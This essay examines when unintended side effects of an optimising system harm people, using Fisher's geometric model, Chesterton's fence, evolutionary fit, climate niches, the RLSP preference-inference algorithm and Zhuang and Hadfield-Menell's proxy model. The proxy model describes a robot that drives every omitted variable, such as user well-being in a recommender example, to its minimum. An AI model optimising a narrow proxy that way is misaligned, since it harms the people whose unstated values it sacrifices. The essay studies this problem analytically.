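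The post's most striking claim is that in many dimensions, "maybe big loss, maybe small win" turns into "definitely medium loss". "Medium" fits the average loss in Fisher's model, which doesn't change as variables are added if the total step does not grow. "Definitely" is accurate only when there are many variables and the step is fairly large. With 100 variables, a step of half the distance to the best combination almost never helps (0.6 percent of the time), but a step of a tenth of the distance helps 31 percent of the time, too often to call the loss definite. Even so, the smaller step's losses over all directions add up to about three and a half times its gains. For a step of that size, the harm premise is comfortably true of the average change but only moderately true of how often changes do harm.

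### Value functions for which the result fails

Where the curve is a straight line, balanced changes have no effect on average. If a charity buys mosquito nets at 5 dollars each and every net does the same amount of good, an unexpected gain of 500 dollars does as much good as an unexpected loss of 500 dollars does harm. In the home heating study, the discomfort penalty is a straight line below 20 °C. At 10 °C, a change of 5 degrees up or down leaves the room 5 or 15 degrees too cold, which averages to the original 10. Concavity guarantees only that balanced changes don't help on average. For them to do harm on average, the curve has to bend within the range of the change.

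When a value function is *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards, balanced changes help on average. For example, someone with 60 dollars who needs a 100-dollar ticket home has little to lose from an even bet of 40 dollars, because they are already stranded and winning would get them home.

Bad situations are often like this, which casts some doubt on the figures for the office at 5 °C. Once an office is too cold to use, further cooling does little more harm, while warming might make it usable again. Biologists avoid the problem by measuring mutations on a logarithmic scale. Tenaillon uses a bell-curve fitness function, e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the best combination, and notes that the average mutation is always harmful, which is true of the logarithm of fitness. With a single trait and d at 3, fitness is 0.011. A step of 1 towards the best setting raises it to 0.135 and a step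 of 1 away lowers it to 0.0003, so the average is about six times the starting fitness. The average logarithm, however, falls from −4.5 to −5. The same two changes are therefore a gain on average if people care about fitness, and a loss if they care about its logarithm. Near the peak, where d is less than 1, the bell curve bends downwards, so small balanced changes are harmful on average by either measure.

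A plateau, such as the comfortable band in the heating study, makes small changes harmless. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, describe a version of Fisher's model in which the loss is the distance from the best combination raised to a power k. When k is 2, the loss is 0.25 at a distance of half a unit and 4 at two units. When k is 8, the loss is only 0.004 at half a unit but 256 at two units, so value is nearly flat close to the best combination and falls steeply further out. Schneemann and colleagues think that some data on hybrids between species fit a high k better. If the things people care about are like that, a long record of harmless side effects would be poor evidence that a somewhat larger one is safe.

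Fisher's model also exaggerates the danger if most of the variables hardly matter. A step of 0.5 among 100 variables helps 0.6 percent of the time. If only nine of those variables affect value, most of the step goes in directions that nobody cares about, so the chance of improvement rises to about 41 percent and the average loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Variables that always move together have a similar effect. For example, the temperatures of fifty rooms on one heating circuit behave more like one variable than fifty. Schneemann and colleagues used the hatching rates of hybrid sunfish embryos to estimate the effective number of dimensions at about nine, though a fish has far more than nine measurable traits. Their estimate is a good reason not to count every measurable feature of the world as a separate dimension, though it doesn't show how many independent things people value.

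Some variables have only two options, and a random change to one of these can have a better than even chance of helping. If seven of ten switches are in the wrong position, flipping one at random helps 70 percent of the time. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) notes that mathematicians had to reconsider Fisher's theory for spaces like this, where a genotype is a string of symbols.

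Finally, there may be several peaks. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review of such models, lists a single best combination as one of Fisher's assumptions. Ridenhour gives an example in which one variable has a lower peak at 1, with a value of 37, and a higher peak at 4, with a value of 64. From the lower peak, a change of 1 in either direction does harm. A change of 3 reaches the higher peak half the time, and the other half of the time the value drops to −800. The larger step is more likely to help, which can't happen with a single peak, but on average it does far more harm than good.

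Separate peaks can appear even when there is only one best setting, as Hwang and colleagues show for combinations of mutations. Suppose an office is at 19 °C and the ideal is 21 °C. A new heater would add 3 degrees and new insulation would add 2, so insulation alone would make the temperature ideal. But if the owners buy the heater first, the room is at 22 °C, and either adding the insulation or removing the heater would take it further from the ideal. They are stuck at a slightly worse peak unless they remove the heater and add the insulation together.

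The geneticist Sewall Wright thought random changes could be useful in such situations. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he suggested that chance shifts in small, partly isolated populations work with natural selection to produce rapid adaptation. A shift may carry one population across a valley, and selection can then take it up the slope on the other side. Other populations may end up somewhere worse, but this is tolerable as long as some survive, much as a bad change to an office matters less if the owners can undo it. It is uncertain how often evolving populations face several peaks. Tenaillon points out that populations in most laboratory experiments end up with similar fitness, which is hard to reconcile with many peaks of different heights.

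## Why present settings might be good ones

In Fisher's model, a random change rarely helps if the present combination is close to the best one relative to the size of the change. The distance to the best combination is an input to the model, so anyone applying the model to the world needs a reason to think that distance is small. It isn't enough to say, as Amodei and colleagues did, that the environment is "already pretty good".

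Four processes could have made present settings match what people want. People may have chosen the setting. They may have kept customs that worked and dropped others. Evolution may have fitted human bodies to the setting. Or people may have arranged their lives around the setting, whatever it was. These processes apply to different variables, and some leave much more room for improvement than others.

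### Settings that people chose

The office thermostat is set to 21 °C because staff turned it up when they felt cold and down when they felt hot. The same kind of adjustment happens with any variable that people notice, can change and have a view about, such as a shop's opening hours or the salt in a soup.

People stop adjusting a setting when the improvement is no longer worth the effort. Suppose again that discomfort is the square of the distance from 21 °C, and that walking to the thermostat is as unpleasant as 1 point of discomfort. Staff will then leave any temperature between 20 and 22 °C alone. If changing the temperature requires a new boiler, and getting one is as bad as 100 points of discomfort, they will put up with anything from 11 to 31 °C. The fact that people chose a setting is therefore a good reason to think it is close to the best if it is easy to change, but a poor reason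 if it is hard to change, since a large gap can then last for years.

A chosen setting also depends on what people could afford. An office may be kept at 17 °C in January because heating is expensive, not because anyone likes that temperature. If a machine's waste heat happened to warm the room to 21 °C, the staff would be pleased, even though the change overrode a deliberate choice.

People can't choose the level of something they don't notice. Nobody can see or smell the carbon dioxide in an office, so its level often depends on a decision about something else, such as shutting the windows against traffic noise. The person who sets the thermostat also may not be the one who sits under the vent, so a setting that is good for one may not be good for the other.

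### An algorithm that infers preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. When a robot arrives in a home, people have already been acting there. If the vases are intact, that is partly because the residents walked around them. Even if the designer forgot to mention vases, the room contains evidence that somebody cares about them.

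The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It needs a description of how the environment works, a list of features that might matter (such as the number of broken vases), and the state in which the robot finds the room. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for a certain number of steps, and that her reward is a weighted sum of the features:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

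The weights represent what Alice wants, and the algorithm estimates them as follows:

1. It starts with a guess at the weights.
2. It works out how Alice would act if the guess were right. She nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and acts almost at random when her options are about equally good.
3. It considers all the histories that could have led to the observed state, and adds up their probabilities.
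4. It adjusts the weights to make the observed state more probable, and repeats the process until further adjustments no longer help.
5. It adds the resulting reward to the one that the designer specified, and the robot plans with the combined reward.

An invented example shows why an intact vase counts as evidence. Suppose that an Alice who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 40 percent of her walks across the room, while an Alice who does care breaks it on 1 percent. Someone who begins with even odds and finds the vase intact after one walk should put the chance that she cares at:

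0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) ≈ 62%

A careless Alice would leave the vase intact through ten walks only 0.6 percent of the time, so the estimated chance that she is careful rises to about 99 percent. But if the vase is in a locked cupboard, it would survive whether or not she was careful, so its survival is not evidence of care.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three other methods. The first follows only the specified reward. The second adds a penalty for any departure from the features of the starting state. The third, *relative reachability*, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

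In the basic test, the designer tells the robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. The robot that follows only the specified reward walks over the vase, and the other three go around it.

The next room contains a toy train that moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for every departure immediately breaks the train to keep its position from changing. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it would help explain the state of the room. But it infers that Alice wants the train intact, so the robot leaves it running.

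In the apple test, the specified reward is zero, so the robot has no stated task. A basket that used to be empty now holds two apples, and there are more on the trees. With RLSP, the robot infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and harvests more. Neither penalty gives the robot a reason to pick an apple.

The battery test checks whether a method allows a side effect that people want. A toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. One of the two spare batteries is gone and the train is still running, so RLSP infers that Alice wants it to keep running. The designer's reward includes the train in the easy version but only the door in the hard version. RLSP delivers the remaining battery in both. The two penalty methods treat picking up a battery as damage, so they succeed in the easy version only when the penalty is small, and they fail in the hard version.

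In the last room, the vase stands on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, and RLSP breaks it.

| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for any departure | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
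| Batteries, easy | Passed | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Passed |
| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Distant vase | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Like the vase in the locked cupboard, the distant vase would have stayed intact whether or not Alice cared about it, so RLSP gives it a weight close to zero. The algorithm does better without information about where Alice started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have broken the vase. The intact vase is then evidence that she cares about it, and the robot goes around it.

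This failure matters a great deal for the harm premise. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human action, so their method wouldn't infer that people want it. They think this matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems. A system that can affect things no human could ever reach will encounter many such cases. In those cases, past human choices give little evidence about what people want, and a general presumption against change may be all that designers have.

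The penalty methods contain such a presumption, which saved the distant vase. But it also stopped them from delivering a battery Alice wanted delivered, and one of them broke a toy train to keep it still. A designer has to choose between these kinds of error or find a way to combine the methods.

Even when RLSP acted correctly, it sometimes got Alice's preferences wrong. It inferred that she disliked batteries, because the missing battery is explained almost equally well by her disliking batteries or wanting the train to work. When it assumed that she had been picking apples for much longer than she had, it inferred that she didn't want them much, since she had collected only two. It is hard to infer a society's preferences from its present state for the same reason. A country whose people want hospitals may still have few of them because it is poor or has only recently begun to build them.

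These were small worlds in which the researchers supplied the features and the rules. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, a 2021 follow-up by David Lindner, Shah and others, replaced both with models learned from data, and its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* classes the 2019 method as one for side effects that are irreversible and frequent. That fits the results, because the algorithm can learn almost nothing from the absence of an accident that would hardly ever have happened.

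### Customs that have lasted

Nobody chose a society's level of trust or designed most of its manners, but both could still be good if people tried many customs over the centuries and kept the ones that worked. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that government is a practical science that requires more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. He therefore recommended "infinite caution" before pulling down an arrangement that has served society "in any tolerable degree" for ages.

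"Tolerable" is a low standard. Burke thought old institutions were worth keeping, not that they were the best possible, and he wrote that inheriting them leaves room for improvement. He told the French they could have repaired the walls of their old constitution and built on its foundations. His view supports careful repairs much more than leaving everything alone.

The economist Friedrich Hayek later explained how useful customs could spread without anyone understanding what they are for. Knowledge of what works is scattered among millions of people, but groups with useful rules tend to prosper and attract imitators. Hayek didn't conclude that people should keep every custom, and he criticised conservatives for being timid about change.

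The best-known version of this caution is *Chesterton's fence*. In *The Thing*, G. K. Chesterton (1929) imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for. Muehlenberg (2022), in *On Chesterton's Fence*, quotes the lines that follow, where Chesterton says that the fence did not grow there, that sleepwalkers did not build it, and that some person had some reason to think it would be good for somebody.

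The argument from choice also applies to choices made by people we can no longer ask, as with Chesterton's fence. Building a fence takes work, so its existence is evidence that someone wanted it. It is weaker evidence that anyone still needs it, since the fence may have been built to keep in a bull that died years ago. Chesterton's rule allows for this, because a reformer who learns about the bull may take the fence down.

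The Alignment Forum entry *Chesterton's fence* states the principle more broadly, as a rule against reform until one understands the reasoning behind the way things are. Applied strictly, this rule would protect customs that arose by accident, because there is no reasoning behind them to understand. Hayek's account raises a similar problem, since a useful custom may have spread without anyone reasoning about it. In such cases it makes more sense to ask what the custom does now than why it began.

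The stricter the selection a custom has survived, the more confidence it deserves. Suppose a society starts with equal numbers of helpful and harmful customs, and each generation drops 5 percent of the helpful ones and 20 percent of the harmful ones. About 59 percent of the remaining customs are helpful after two generations, and about 85 percent after ten. By this reasoning, an old custom deserves more trust than a new one, provided that conditions have stayed much the same.

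The calculation also assumes that people are free to drop what harms them. If a custom harms most people but benefits those with the power to enforce it, it may be no more likely to disappear than a helpful one. In that case, the helpful share stays at 50 percent no matter how many generations pass. Burke's book defends inherited wealth and some preference for high birth, which may have lasted because they worked or because their beneficiaries were in charge.

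A system that shifts an omitted variable as a by-product fails Chesterton's test, because it removes the fence before anyone has asked why it was there. Some of the fences will turn out to be useless, but nobody had a chance to identify them first.

### Bodies that evolved for present conditions

Human bodies tolerate only small changes in some variables. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, and US workplace safety rules classify air with less than 19.5 percent as oxygen-deficient. The pH of healthy arterial blood, a measure of its acidity, stays between about 7.35 and 7.45. The body also regulates blood sugar closely. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report that a short period of mental effort lowers blood sugar by about 5 percent, or 0.2 millimoles per litre.

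Natural selection produced these fits in different ways. It shaped blood sugar directly, because bodies that regulated it well left more descendants. It adapted lungs and blood to the oxygen already in the air, a level that human evolution did not set. If that level had been different, different lungs might have evolved, and 21 percent oxygen might have been harmful.

Human bodies evolve very slowly to suit new conditions. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 10 percent takes about 2,300 years. A change that a machine causes over a few decades happens much faster than bodies can evolve to suit it.

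The record of medicine suggests that it is hard to alter a body safely, even on purpose. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. They also cite estimates that medical care causes 2 to 4 percent of deaths in the United States. These estimates leave out the deaths that medicine prevents, so they don't show that treatment does more harm than good today. But doctors choose treatments to help the patient, and changes that nobody chose for that purpose would probably do worse.

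Bostrom and Sandberg turn this caution into a question, which they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Anyone who proposes to improve a healthy body should ask why humans haven't already evolved to be that way. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, each of which is also a reason an evolved setting may not be the best one for people today.

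One reason a present setting might not be a good one is that the trade-offs have changed. Where food was scarce and unreliable, craving rich food and storing plenty of fat helped people survive. In wealthy societies, obesity and diabetes are now bigger risks than hunger, so many people's appetites are larger than is good for them. Blood that clots quickly was valuable when wounds were common, but it also raises the risk of dangerous clots, which matters more now that wounds are rare. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a heavy burden for a hungry hunter-gatherer but is trivial for somebody with plenty of food.

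People's values differ from evolutionary fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. Contraception reduces fitness, but many people are very glad to have it. Jealousy, anxiety and boredom may have helped human ancestors reproduce, but they make life worse for people who feel them. Greater compassion might have handicapped an individual who spared enemies while benefiting everyone else.

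The last is that evolution can't reach some improvements. Living cells can't make a titanium skeleton, however useful one might be. Evolution can also get stuck at a lower peak, like the office that bought a heater before it considered insulation. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection can't easily remove it in small steps. Inheritance sets limits too. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease, and when both parents carry one copy, each child has a 25 percent chance of inheriting two.

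These exceptions support deliberate changes much more than unguided ones. Someone who knows that appetites are too high can try to lower them, whereas a change that comes about as a by-product may raise or lower them. Even a change in the intended direction can do harm. Bostrom and Sandberg note that losing weight has its own risks, and that mildly overweight people have lower mortality than underweight or obese people. Meeting the challenge removes one reason to expect harm, but doesn't show that an intervention is safe.

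The same question applies to an office that is always at 21 °C: if 23 °C would be better, why hasn't anyone turned the heating up? The temperature may have been set when the staff did physical work, and they now sit at desks. The person who controls the heating may care mainly about the gas bill, or the boiler may be unable to reach 23 °C. If none of these is true, the staff probably prefer 21 °C.

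### Lives arranged around the present

People drive on the left in some countries and on the right in others, and neither side is clearly better. But if a country switched sides overnight without warning, many people would die. Its roads, cars and habits all fit the present side, so that side is better for now.

Arrangement differs from the other explanations mainly in that people fit their lives to the setting, whereas choosing a temperature or dropping a bad custom brings the setting closer to what they want. The setting needn't be good in itself, and nobody needs to have chosen it or even been able to change it. The fit between human lungs and the air is similar, except that evolution produced the fit and people can't redo it within a lifetime.

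Climate is the largest example. Xu, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the human climate niche*, compared maps of human population with maps of climate, both for today and for periods up to 6,000 years ago. Most people have always lived in a small part of the available range. The main peak is at a mean annual temperature of about 11 to 15 °C, with a smaller one at about 20 to 25 °C, largely in the region of the Indian monsoon. (These averages include nights and winters, so they are lower than a comfortable room temperature.)

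Xu and colleagues think that 11 to 15 °C suits people better, and that people didn't stay in these places only because their ancestors farmed there. About half of the world's population depends on small farms, where heat makes physical work harder, and high temperatures also affect mood and thinking. They also cite a study of 166 countries that compared warmer and cooler years within each country and found that economic output was highest at about 13 °C. This is good evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. If people had just adapted to their local climate, an unusually warm year should hurt cold countries as well as hot ones, and there would be no single best temperature for all of them.

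But the way people have arranged things may still matter. The smaller peak shows that very many people live well outside the main band. The range of rainfall in which people live has also widened over the past few centuries, so at least some climatic limits can change. And much of the harm from a changing climate arises because cities, farms and borders stay where they are while suitable temperatures move.

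Xu and colleagues estimated how large the mismatch could become by 2070, in a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth. Places now near 13 °C would mostly be near 20 °C. About 3.5 billion people would live at an average of 29 °C or more, a climate found today on only 0.8 percent of the Earth's land, mainly in the Sahara. To keep the historical distribution across temperatures, about 3.5 billion people would have to move. With strong cuts in emissions, the number falls to about 1.5 billion. These aren't forecasts of migration, since many people would adapt where they are, and conditions in some colder places would improve. *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (Lenton, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that climate change has already put more than 600 million people, about 9 percent of the population, outside the historical range.

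When the harm comes from a broken arrangement, its size depends on the speed of the change as well as the distance. Suppose that people can adapt fully to any temperature, that they close half of the remaining gap each decade, and that each decade costs them the square of the gap they face at its start. After a sudden shift of 4 degrees, the gaps are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total cost is:

4² + 2² + 1² + 0.5² + … ≈ 21

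If the same shift happens at 1 degree per decade, the gap never reaches 2 degrees and the total harm is about 11. At half a degree per decade, it is about 7. In each case people end up as well off as they were at the start, so all of the harm comes from the transition.

Arrangement therefore supports the frequency version of the harm premise unusually strongly in the short run. If everything fits the present setting perfectly, any change does harm at first, even one towards a setting that people would have preferred if they had started from scratch. The support is much weaker in the long run, because people can rearrange their lives around the new setting and may come to prefer it.

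When someone changes a setting, most of what people have built around it belongs to others. A family chooses a home to suit a job, a school and a grandmother who lives nearby. If the job moves to another city, the family may have to find a new home and school and live far from the grandmother, even if the new job is better. Older people often have more to lose from such a move because they have had longer to arrange their lives and have less time to do it again. A larger or faster change disrupts more of these arrangements at once, and each is harder to repair when the things it depends on are also disrupted.

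It also usually takes longer to build something than to break it. Suppose that 2 percent of a society's working arrangements break each year. In the long run, the share that works is:

repair rate / (repair rate + breakage rate)

The same unguided changes do much more damage where repairs are slow. Suppose 2 percent of working arrangements break each year and people repair half of the broken ones. About 96 percent then work at any time, and if unguided changes double the breakage rate to 4 percent, the share falls only to about 93 percent. If people can repair only 2 percent of the broken ones each year, half of the arrangements work to begin with, and doubling the breakage rate cuts this to a third.

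People who choose a change can try it in one town, see what breaks, and stop while the damage is still easy to repair. Changes that are by-products of something else rarely get such a trial, because nobody set out to make them.

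## How good the present must be for the argument to hold

Whether present settings are good enough for the harm premise to hold depends on what a system would replace them with. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model that can be used to compare the present settings with their replacements. In it, a human wants to improve the world but has to work through a robot, which can stand for any AI system.

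The human in the model values L variables, scaled so that more is always better. Temperature, for example, would have to enter as thermal comfort, because a room can be too hot or too cold. *True utility* is a score that depends on all L variables and rises whenever one of them rises. The human can't write them all down, so the robot maximises a *proxy*, a simpler score that depends on only J of them. The rest are the omitted variables.

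Each variable has a minimum. Every state of the world requires some amount of resources, which rises with each variable, and the robot can reach only states that require no more than a fixed amount. Once the robot has used all the resources available, it can raise one variable only by lowering another. It moves gradually through the reachable states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, but the model doesn't specify the route.

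### Why omitted variables fall to their minimum

Theorem 1 in the paper states that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted variable is at its minimum there. The proof shows that any other final state would lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot has settled in a state where an omitted variable, such as air quality, is above its minimum.
2. Making the air slightly worse lowers the cost of the state, because cost depends on every variable.
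3. The robot can spend the savings on a small increase in a variable that the proxy includes.
4. The proxy doesn't depend on air quality, so its score rises.
5. The original state therefore didn't have the highest possible proxy score, and the robot had no reason to settle there.

This proves the movement premise for worlds that fit the model. The proof assumes that every variable uses some of the budget, which isn't always realistic. For example, quiet uses none of the energy-saving controller's budget, because it comes from switching off the fans, so the theorem doesn't apply.

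The theorem doesn't prove the harm premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the human forgot to mention something that uses a lot of resources and hardly matters, letting it fall to its minimum may be the right decision. More generally, the omitted variables get worse while the variables in the proxy get better, so people are worse off overall only if the losses are bigger than the gains.

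### A recommendation system with four variables

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four variables. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the variables can add up to at most 100.

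Because the variables are squared, each further increase of the same size uses more of the budget. Raising a variable from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The example fits the model only if no variable can go below zero, because −3 would use as much of the budget as 3.

The best possible state has all four variables at 5, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the robot maximises the sum of those two, both end at √50, or about 7.07, while diversity and well-being end at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

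Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the starting state only as one with high diversity and well-being, so the starting numbers here are invented. If all four variables start at 4, true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. If they all start at 3, it rises from 12 to 14.1. The robot reduces diversity and well-being to zero in both cases, but people end up worse off overall only in the first, where they started with more.

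The next table shows what happens on the way there if the robot uses its whole budget and keeps the two omitted variables equal.

| Diversity and well-being, each | Revenue and engagement quality, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |

Starting each variable at 4 leaves 36 units of the budget unused. The robot can spend them on revenue and engagement quality without reducing anything, which raises true utility from 16 to 19.7. True utility then falls as the robot takes resources from the omitted variables, diversity and well-being, and it drops below 16 only when they are below 1. When the robot reduces them from 1 each to 0, it gives up 2 points in total for 0.14 points of revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's graph of the example also has an early rise, a plateau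 and a rapid fall.

The table also shows how much a minimum standard can help. If a law kept diversity and well-being from falling below 2, the robot would finish at 17.6, which is better than a start at 3 or 4 each.

### The share of the best total that the present must exceed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't calculate how good the starting state has to be, but some simple arithmetic extends their example to any number of variables. Suppose that true utility is the sum of L variables, none of which can go below zero, and that their squares can add up to at most R². In the best state, each variable is at R/√L, so the total is R√L. A robot that maximises the sum of J variables raises each of them to R/√J and reduces the rest to zero, for a total of R√J. The outcome is therefore a loss if:

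present total > √(J/L) × best total

| Variables in the proxy | Share of the best total that the present must exceed | Largest possible loss, as a share of the best total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 of 4 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 of 4 | 87% | 13% |
| 99 of 100 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The narrower the proxy, the less good the present has to be. A society that has achieved only a fifth of what is possible would still lose from a robot that maximises one variable in a hundred. With a nearly complete proxy, only a nearly perfect society would lose, and it wouldn't lose much.

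These percentages depend on how quickly the resources needed for each extra unit of a variable increase. If the budget limits the sum of the variables raised to the power p, instead of the sum of their squares, the threshold is (J/L)^(1 − 1/p). With half of the variables in the proxy, this is 71 percent when p is 2 and 59 percent when p is 4. When p is 1, every unit takes the same amount of resources, so the robot can move resources between variables without changing their sum and never leaves people worse off. In this example, the harm occurs because pushing a few variables very high takes more and more resources per unit.

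The percentages also depend on true utility being a sum, which lets a large amount of one thing make up for the absence of another.

### Theorem 2 and compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem describes when an incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The condition involves *compact* sets. In this setting, a set of points is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction, like a disk with its rim.

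The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the states within the budget that have a true utility of at least u form a compact set, ignoring the variables' minimums. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain loosely that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable.

Theorem 2 states that this condition holds if and only if, for any level of true utility u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted variable, there is a number B such that if the variable's minimum is below B, the robot eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

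An example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's analysis of the model, helps to show how this works. People value happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, and the budget is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The proxy is happiness alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness at 4.25, which is also the total. If the minimum is −2, happiness rises only to 4.30 and the total is 2.30. If the minimum is −10, happiness is 4.32 and the total is −5.68. Lowering beauty further adds almost no happiness, but the robot does it anyway because beauty doesn't count toward the proxy. A low enough minimum can therefore make the total arbitrarily low.

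Compactness fails when a trade-off stays worthwhile however far it is taken. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each time the robot lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, people lose 1 point of utility and gain 2, for a net gain of 1. Whatever the lower limit on x, the state that maximises the proxy is also the best one for people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical assumptions, compactness follows from diminishing returns, meaning that the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as a variable rises. Diminishing returns are similar to the concavity that makes balanced random changes harmful on average, but they can come from rising costs as well as from falling benefits.

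### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they started. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, written ⟨3, 3⟩, and neither can fall below 0. The robot moves the world to ⟨4.25, 0⟩, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If the world starts at ⟨2, 2⟩ instead, the robot moves it to the same state, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on where the world starts.

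Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough minimum as a second condition for harm, although an earlier supplement to their paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), named only compactness as the key criterion. They also write that giving the robot a single fixed proxy "reliably leads to" a loss compared with the initial state. This overstates Theorem 2, because a variable's actual minimum may not be low enough.

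Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any true utility that has a worst possible value. If that value is 0, every state scores at least 0, so the condition would require all the states within the budget to form a compact set. They don't, because without the minimums the variables can decrease without limit.

Neth shows why this is a problem by replacing x + y with a bounded score:

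1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

This score always lies between 0 and 1, and it ranks every state in the same order as x + y does. Compactness now fails, yet the robot still moves the world from ⟨3, 3⟩ to ⟨4.25, 0⟩, which people like less. So someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get has just as much reason to worry about this robot.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. Call a state feasible if it respects both the budget and the minimums. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted variable above its minimum. By Theorem 1, every omitted variable is at its minimum in the robot's final state, so under Minimal Balance that state doesn't have the highest true utility.

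Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If the variables were people dividing a fixed sum of money, the proxy would represent only some of them, and a good settlement wouldn't leave everyone else with nothing. Minimal Balance is plausible when the omitted variables matter, but it can fail. Suppose that any level of x uses eight times as much of the budget as the same level of y and is worth half as much, so that the budget is 8 × 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility is x + 2y. If neither can fall below 0, the best state is ⟨0, 3.58⟩, which is also the state that a robot maximising only y would bring about.

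Minimal Balance compares the outcome with the best possible state, not with the present as the harm premise does. Neth defines a loss for each comparison. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible true utility minus the final true utility, and *actual proxy loss* is the present true utility minus the final one. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best state is ⟨3.32, 3.32⟩, with a total of 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the world starts. If the world starts at ⟨3, 3⟩, the actual loss is 1.75. If it starts at ⟨2, 2⟩, the actual loss is −0.25, which is a small gain.

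*Actual Balance* is the condition that concerns the present. It holds if there is an omitted variable such that:

- the variable is above its minimum at present, and
- the present is better than every feasible state in which that variable is at its minimum.

By Theorem 1, the robot's final state has the variable at its minimum. Under Actual Balance, the present is better than every such state, so a loss is guaranteed. In the example, the highest possible total with beauty at 0 is 4.25, so ⟨3, 3⟩, with a total of 6, satisfies Actual Balance, and ⟨2, 2⟩, with a total of 4, doesn't.

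This is a precise and weaker form of the claim that the world is already pretty good. The present doesn't have to be close to the best, and there can be many ways to improve it. In the example, any total above 4.25, or 64 percent of the best total, is enough. Actual Balance also allows omitted variables to fall somewhat without harm. From ⟨3, 3⟩, the robot could lower beauty to 2 and use the rest of the budget to raise happiness to 4, and the total would still be 6.

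Another advantage of Actual Balance is that it depends only on how people rank states, whereas whether a state is "close to the best" depends on the scale. ⟨2, 2⟩ gets 60 percent of the best possible score on the original scale and 98 percent on Neth's bounded scale. The robot improves on it slightly in both cases, so we can't tell from either percentage whether to expect harm. The √(J/L) threshold also depends on the scale, since it applies only when the sum of the variables is the right measure of value.

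### When Actual Balance is easy to satisfy

How good the present must be to satisfy Actual Balance depends mostly on whether any omitted variable is essential. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. This may encourage useful work at first, but eventually the staff send journals many variations on the same paper. Publishing many more papers might make up for a slight fall in their significance, but no number would make up for their having no significance at all. If that is right, even a mediocre department satisfies Actual Balance, as long as some of its papers matter.

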